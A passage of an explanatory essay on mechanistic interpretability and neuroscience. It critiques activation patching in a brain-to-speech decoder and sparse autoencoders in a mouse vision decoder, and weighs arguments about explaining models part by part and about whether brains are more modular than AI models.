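Even so, nobody can test every combination of interventions. The Transmitter's *Trading places* cites theoretical work showing that, in the worst case, the number of interventions needed to understand a circuit fully grows exponentially with the number of units. On the chip, disabling each transistor alone takes 3,510 experiments, and disabling every pair takes about 6.2 million. The number of possible combinations of transistors has more than 1,000 digits. Real networks may be far from the worst case, and a good hypothesis can rule out most combinations in advance, but complete access doesn't supply that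 hypothesis. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial data with every activation available, and most of the SAEs still missed most of the true features.

### Inside a brain-to-speech decoder

Some researchers have begun to apply interpretability methods to networks that decode brain activity. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Brain-to-Speech Models Across Speech Modes*, Maghsoudi and Mishra (2026) used recordings from one person with electrodes deep in the brain. The person spoke sentences aloud, mimed them silently or imagined saying them. The decoder predicts a spectrogram, which charts how strong each sound frequency is over time. Its predictions correlated with the correct spectrograms at 0.75 for spoken, 0.73 for imagined and 0.57 for mimed sentences.

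The researchers then used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another. They ran the decoder on a spoken sentence, copied a layer's activations, and put them into the same layer while the decoder processed the imagined version. Replacing the whole layer gave a score of 0.95.

That result is less impressive than it looks, because if the whole layer comes from the spoken run, nothing from the imagined recording reaches the later layers and the output has to be the same as for the spoken sentence. The score should have been 0.75, and the higher figure suggests that the two tests used different recordings or different scoring. Maghsoudi and Mishra also conclude that the gap between speech modes comes mainly from how the decoder organises information, not from the quality of the signal. The experiment can't show this, because copying activations from a spoken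 run also carries over any advantage in the quality of the spoken recording.

Replacing part of a layer is more informative. In one test on the first layer, which has 64 units, the researchers kept the matching spoken activations in a chosen group of 16 units and filled the other 48 with activations from a different spoken sentence. The score was 0.67, compared with 0.56 when they kept 16 units at random, so the useful information was somewhat concentrated. But none of the four groups of 16 they tested was indispensable, since the score stayed at 0.93 or 0.94 when they put imagined activations into any one of them during a spoken sentence.

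Replacing single units had little effect. When the researchers replaced more and more units, starting with those that had helped most individually, the score first rose and then fell. They conclude that a limited group of units is responsible for the transfer and that adding more causes interference. The order of replacement may explain some of the fall, since the units that did the most harm individually were replaced last. The most helpful unit also varied between sentences. The five units that most often ranked first together did so for between 9.5 and 35 per cent of 200 sentences, depending on the layer and the pair of speech modes.

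These findings are about one trained decoder, because the researchers changed only its activations, not the person's brain activity. *Understanding Information Processing in Human Brain by Interpreting Machine Learning Models* (2020) warns that a different learning method would represent the same task very differently. Maghsoudi and Mishra recommend repeating the work with other networks and more people. They also infer that two speech modes lie on a continuum, because the output changed smoothly as they blended activations from the two. This is weak evidence even about the decoder, since blending activations gradually will usually change a network's output gradually.

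### An SAE in a decoder of mouse vision

Freeman, Shamash and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, added an SAE to POYO+, a transformer trained on recordings from the visual cortex of 256 mice. The mice watched stimuli that included moving stripes, and the transformer estimated the stripes' direction and how quickly they passed. The SAE turned the 64 activations of a late layer into 192 features. With the SAE added, accuracy fell from about 45 per cent to just over 40 for both properties, still well above chance.

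The features were more selective than the original units, but not very selective. A typical feature responded to 40 per cent of the combinations of direction and speed, compared with 90 per cent for a typical unit. Setting the features for one direction to zero mainly harmed recognition of that direction. This shows that the decoder's output depended on these features, but the test is an easy one because only a weighted sum separates the SAE from the output.

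The SAE features also carried information about neuron type, which the transformer had never had to predict. The recordings came from mice in which only certain types of neuron lit up when active, and a separate classifier could identify the type from the SAE features. When Freeman and colleagues removed features linked to SST cells, a type of inhibitory neuron, the classifier's accuracy for those cells fell from 0.73 to 0.56, while its accuracy for VIP cells, another inhibitory type, did not change significantly. Some information about SST cells remained because other features responded to both types. Because the classifier was separate from the transformer, the test shows which features carried the information, but not whether the transformer used it to work out what the mouse saw.

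The study gives some indirect evidence about the brain. VIP cells are known for strong tuning to direction, and across eight SAEs, the features linked to them had more and larger negative weights for direction than those linked to SST cells. This suggests that the decoder learned something real about the cells. But biologists already knew about this difference, and confirming an unknown one would take new recordings.

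Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, describes how to avoid the problem of the intermediate decoder by applying a kind of SAE directly to the neurons' activity. The method, DUNL, describes a neuron's activity as a sum of a few standard responses, each with its own timing and strength. In dopamine neurons, it separated a response to an event's value from a response to how striking the event was. Ba still asks whether such components are the true ones, since a person has to label them afterwards.

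### The case against explaining a model part by part

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in an AI Frontiers essay, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, that looking for mechanisms is the wrong approach. Complex systems have huge numbers of weakly connected parts, and scientists usually study them at a higher level. Meteorologists, for example, don't track every molecule of air. A large model's weights take up terabytes, while a person can grasp perhaps a paragraph, or about a kilobyte, so the explanation would have to be a billion times smaller than the model. If that were possible, they suggest, engineers could probably have built a much simpler model in the first place. A short explanation also leaves out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

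They cite past interpretability research as evidence. In 2023, for example, DeepMind researchers spent months tracing how the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla did one task. The units they identified explained its behaviour less well when the task's format changed slightly.

The argument about size applies most strongly to complete explanations. A paragraph can't describe all of a city's traffic, but it may be enough to explain why one bridge is blocked every morning. Replacing Texas with California in a model's activations likewise tested an explanation of a single answer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, and that one can define how well an explanation fits a model. They may be right, but an accurate explanation could still be too long to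 use. An explanation that holds for a thousand ordinary prompts may also fail on an important unusual one, so the objection about unusual cases still stands.

Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many units that correspond to properties such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens them. Speech implants offer some support for working at this level, since their decoders succeed without a wiring diagram of the cortex. But representation engineering also needs parts, because strengthening honesty without changing the model's other abilities requires the pattern for honesty to be separable. The disagreement is therefore partly about how large the parts should be. Weather forecasters, likewise, ignore molecules but still divide the air into many small blocks and calculate the wind and pressure in each.

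According to another article in The Transmitter, a large group of neuroscientists argued in 2019 for an even higher level of explanation, based on network architecture and learning algorithms instead of detailed biological mechanisms. This approach could explain why many networks develop similar representations, but it would be less useful for finding out why one model gave a particular wrong answer.

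### Are brains more modular than models?

In 1953, James Olds and Peter Milner found places in rats' brains where an electric current acted as a reward, and similar stimulation has since worked in every vertebrate tested. The essay *the case for radical optimism about interpretability* likens such experiments to studying alien AIs with 1960s technology and at most ten oversized electrodes per AI, a project from which few people would expect much progress. It suggests that brains may be easier to interpret than artificial networks of the same size, partly because their sparse connections and limited energy favor keeping each computation in one place.

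Some training methods may lead models to store the same concept in several units. Dropout, for example, switches off randomly chosen units during training. If each unit has a 10 per cent chance of being off, a concept stored in one unit is lost a tenth of the time. Storing it in each of three units cuts that risk to one in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), but makes the concept harder for researchers to locate.

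Reward stimulation is good evidence that some functions are localised and repeatable. It is weaker evidence that they are separable, because a current can be rewarding and have other effects too. A reader of the essay objected that the stimulated regions only roughly match the human idea of reward, and that relying on such a rough match to control a very capable AI would be dangerous. The author replied that the point was only that networks can be much more interpretable than current models. Jonas and Kording also doubt how modular brain areas are, since close study of single areas has often found neurons with very different responses.

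If brains are more modular than AI models, evidence against modularity in brains should worry AI researchers more than evidence for it should encourage them. For instance, the motor cortex mixes signals even though the need to keep wiring short favours order, which makes it less surprising that a language model mixes signals too. But a clean map in the brain gives little reason to expect one in a model.

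### Borrowing methods and their mistakes

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) argues for using neuroscience methods in interpretability. Both fields study systems that nobody designed to be understood, with millions or billions of units that transform their inputs in ways that are hard to follow. Neuroscientists have spent decades developing tools to study single neurons and populations of neurons, and interpretability researchers often reinvent them.

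The strongest reply is that the tools can mislead in both fields. The Transmitter describes "localization illusions", in which an intervention wrongly links part of a network to a function. Researchers have also found that changing weights outside the part they had identified could alter the same behaviour. Summaries that reduce a network's activity to a few dimensions may also describe its behaviour well on familiar data but badly on new data.

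But these failures are also a reason for the two fields to work together. Researchers can often find out that a method has misled them about an artificial network, which is much harder to do with a patient. Jonas and Kording recommend testing methods on man-made systems whose workings are known before trusting them on brains. Such a test can expose a bad method, but a method that passes may still fail on a brain or a language model.
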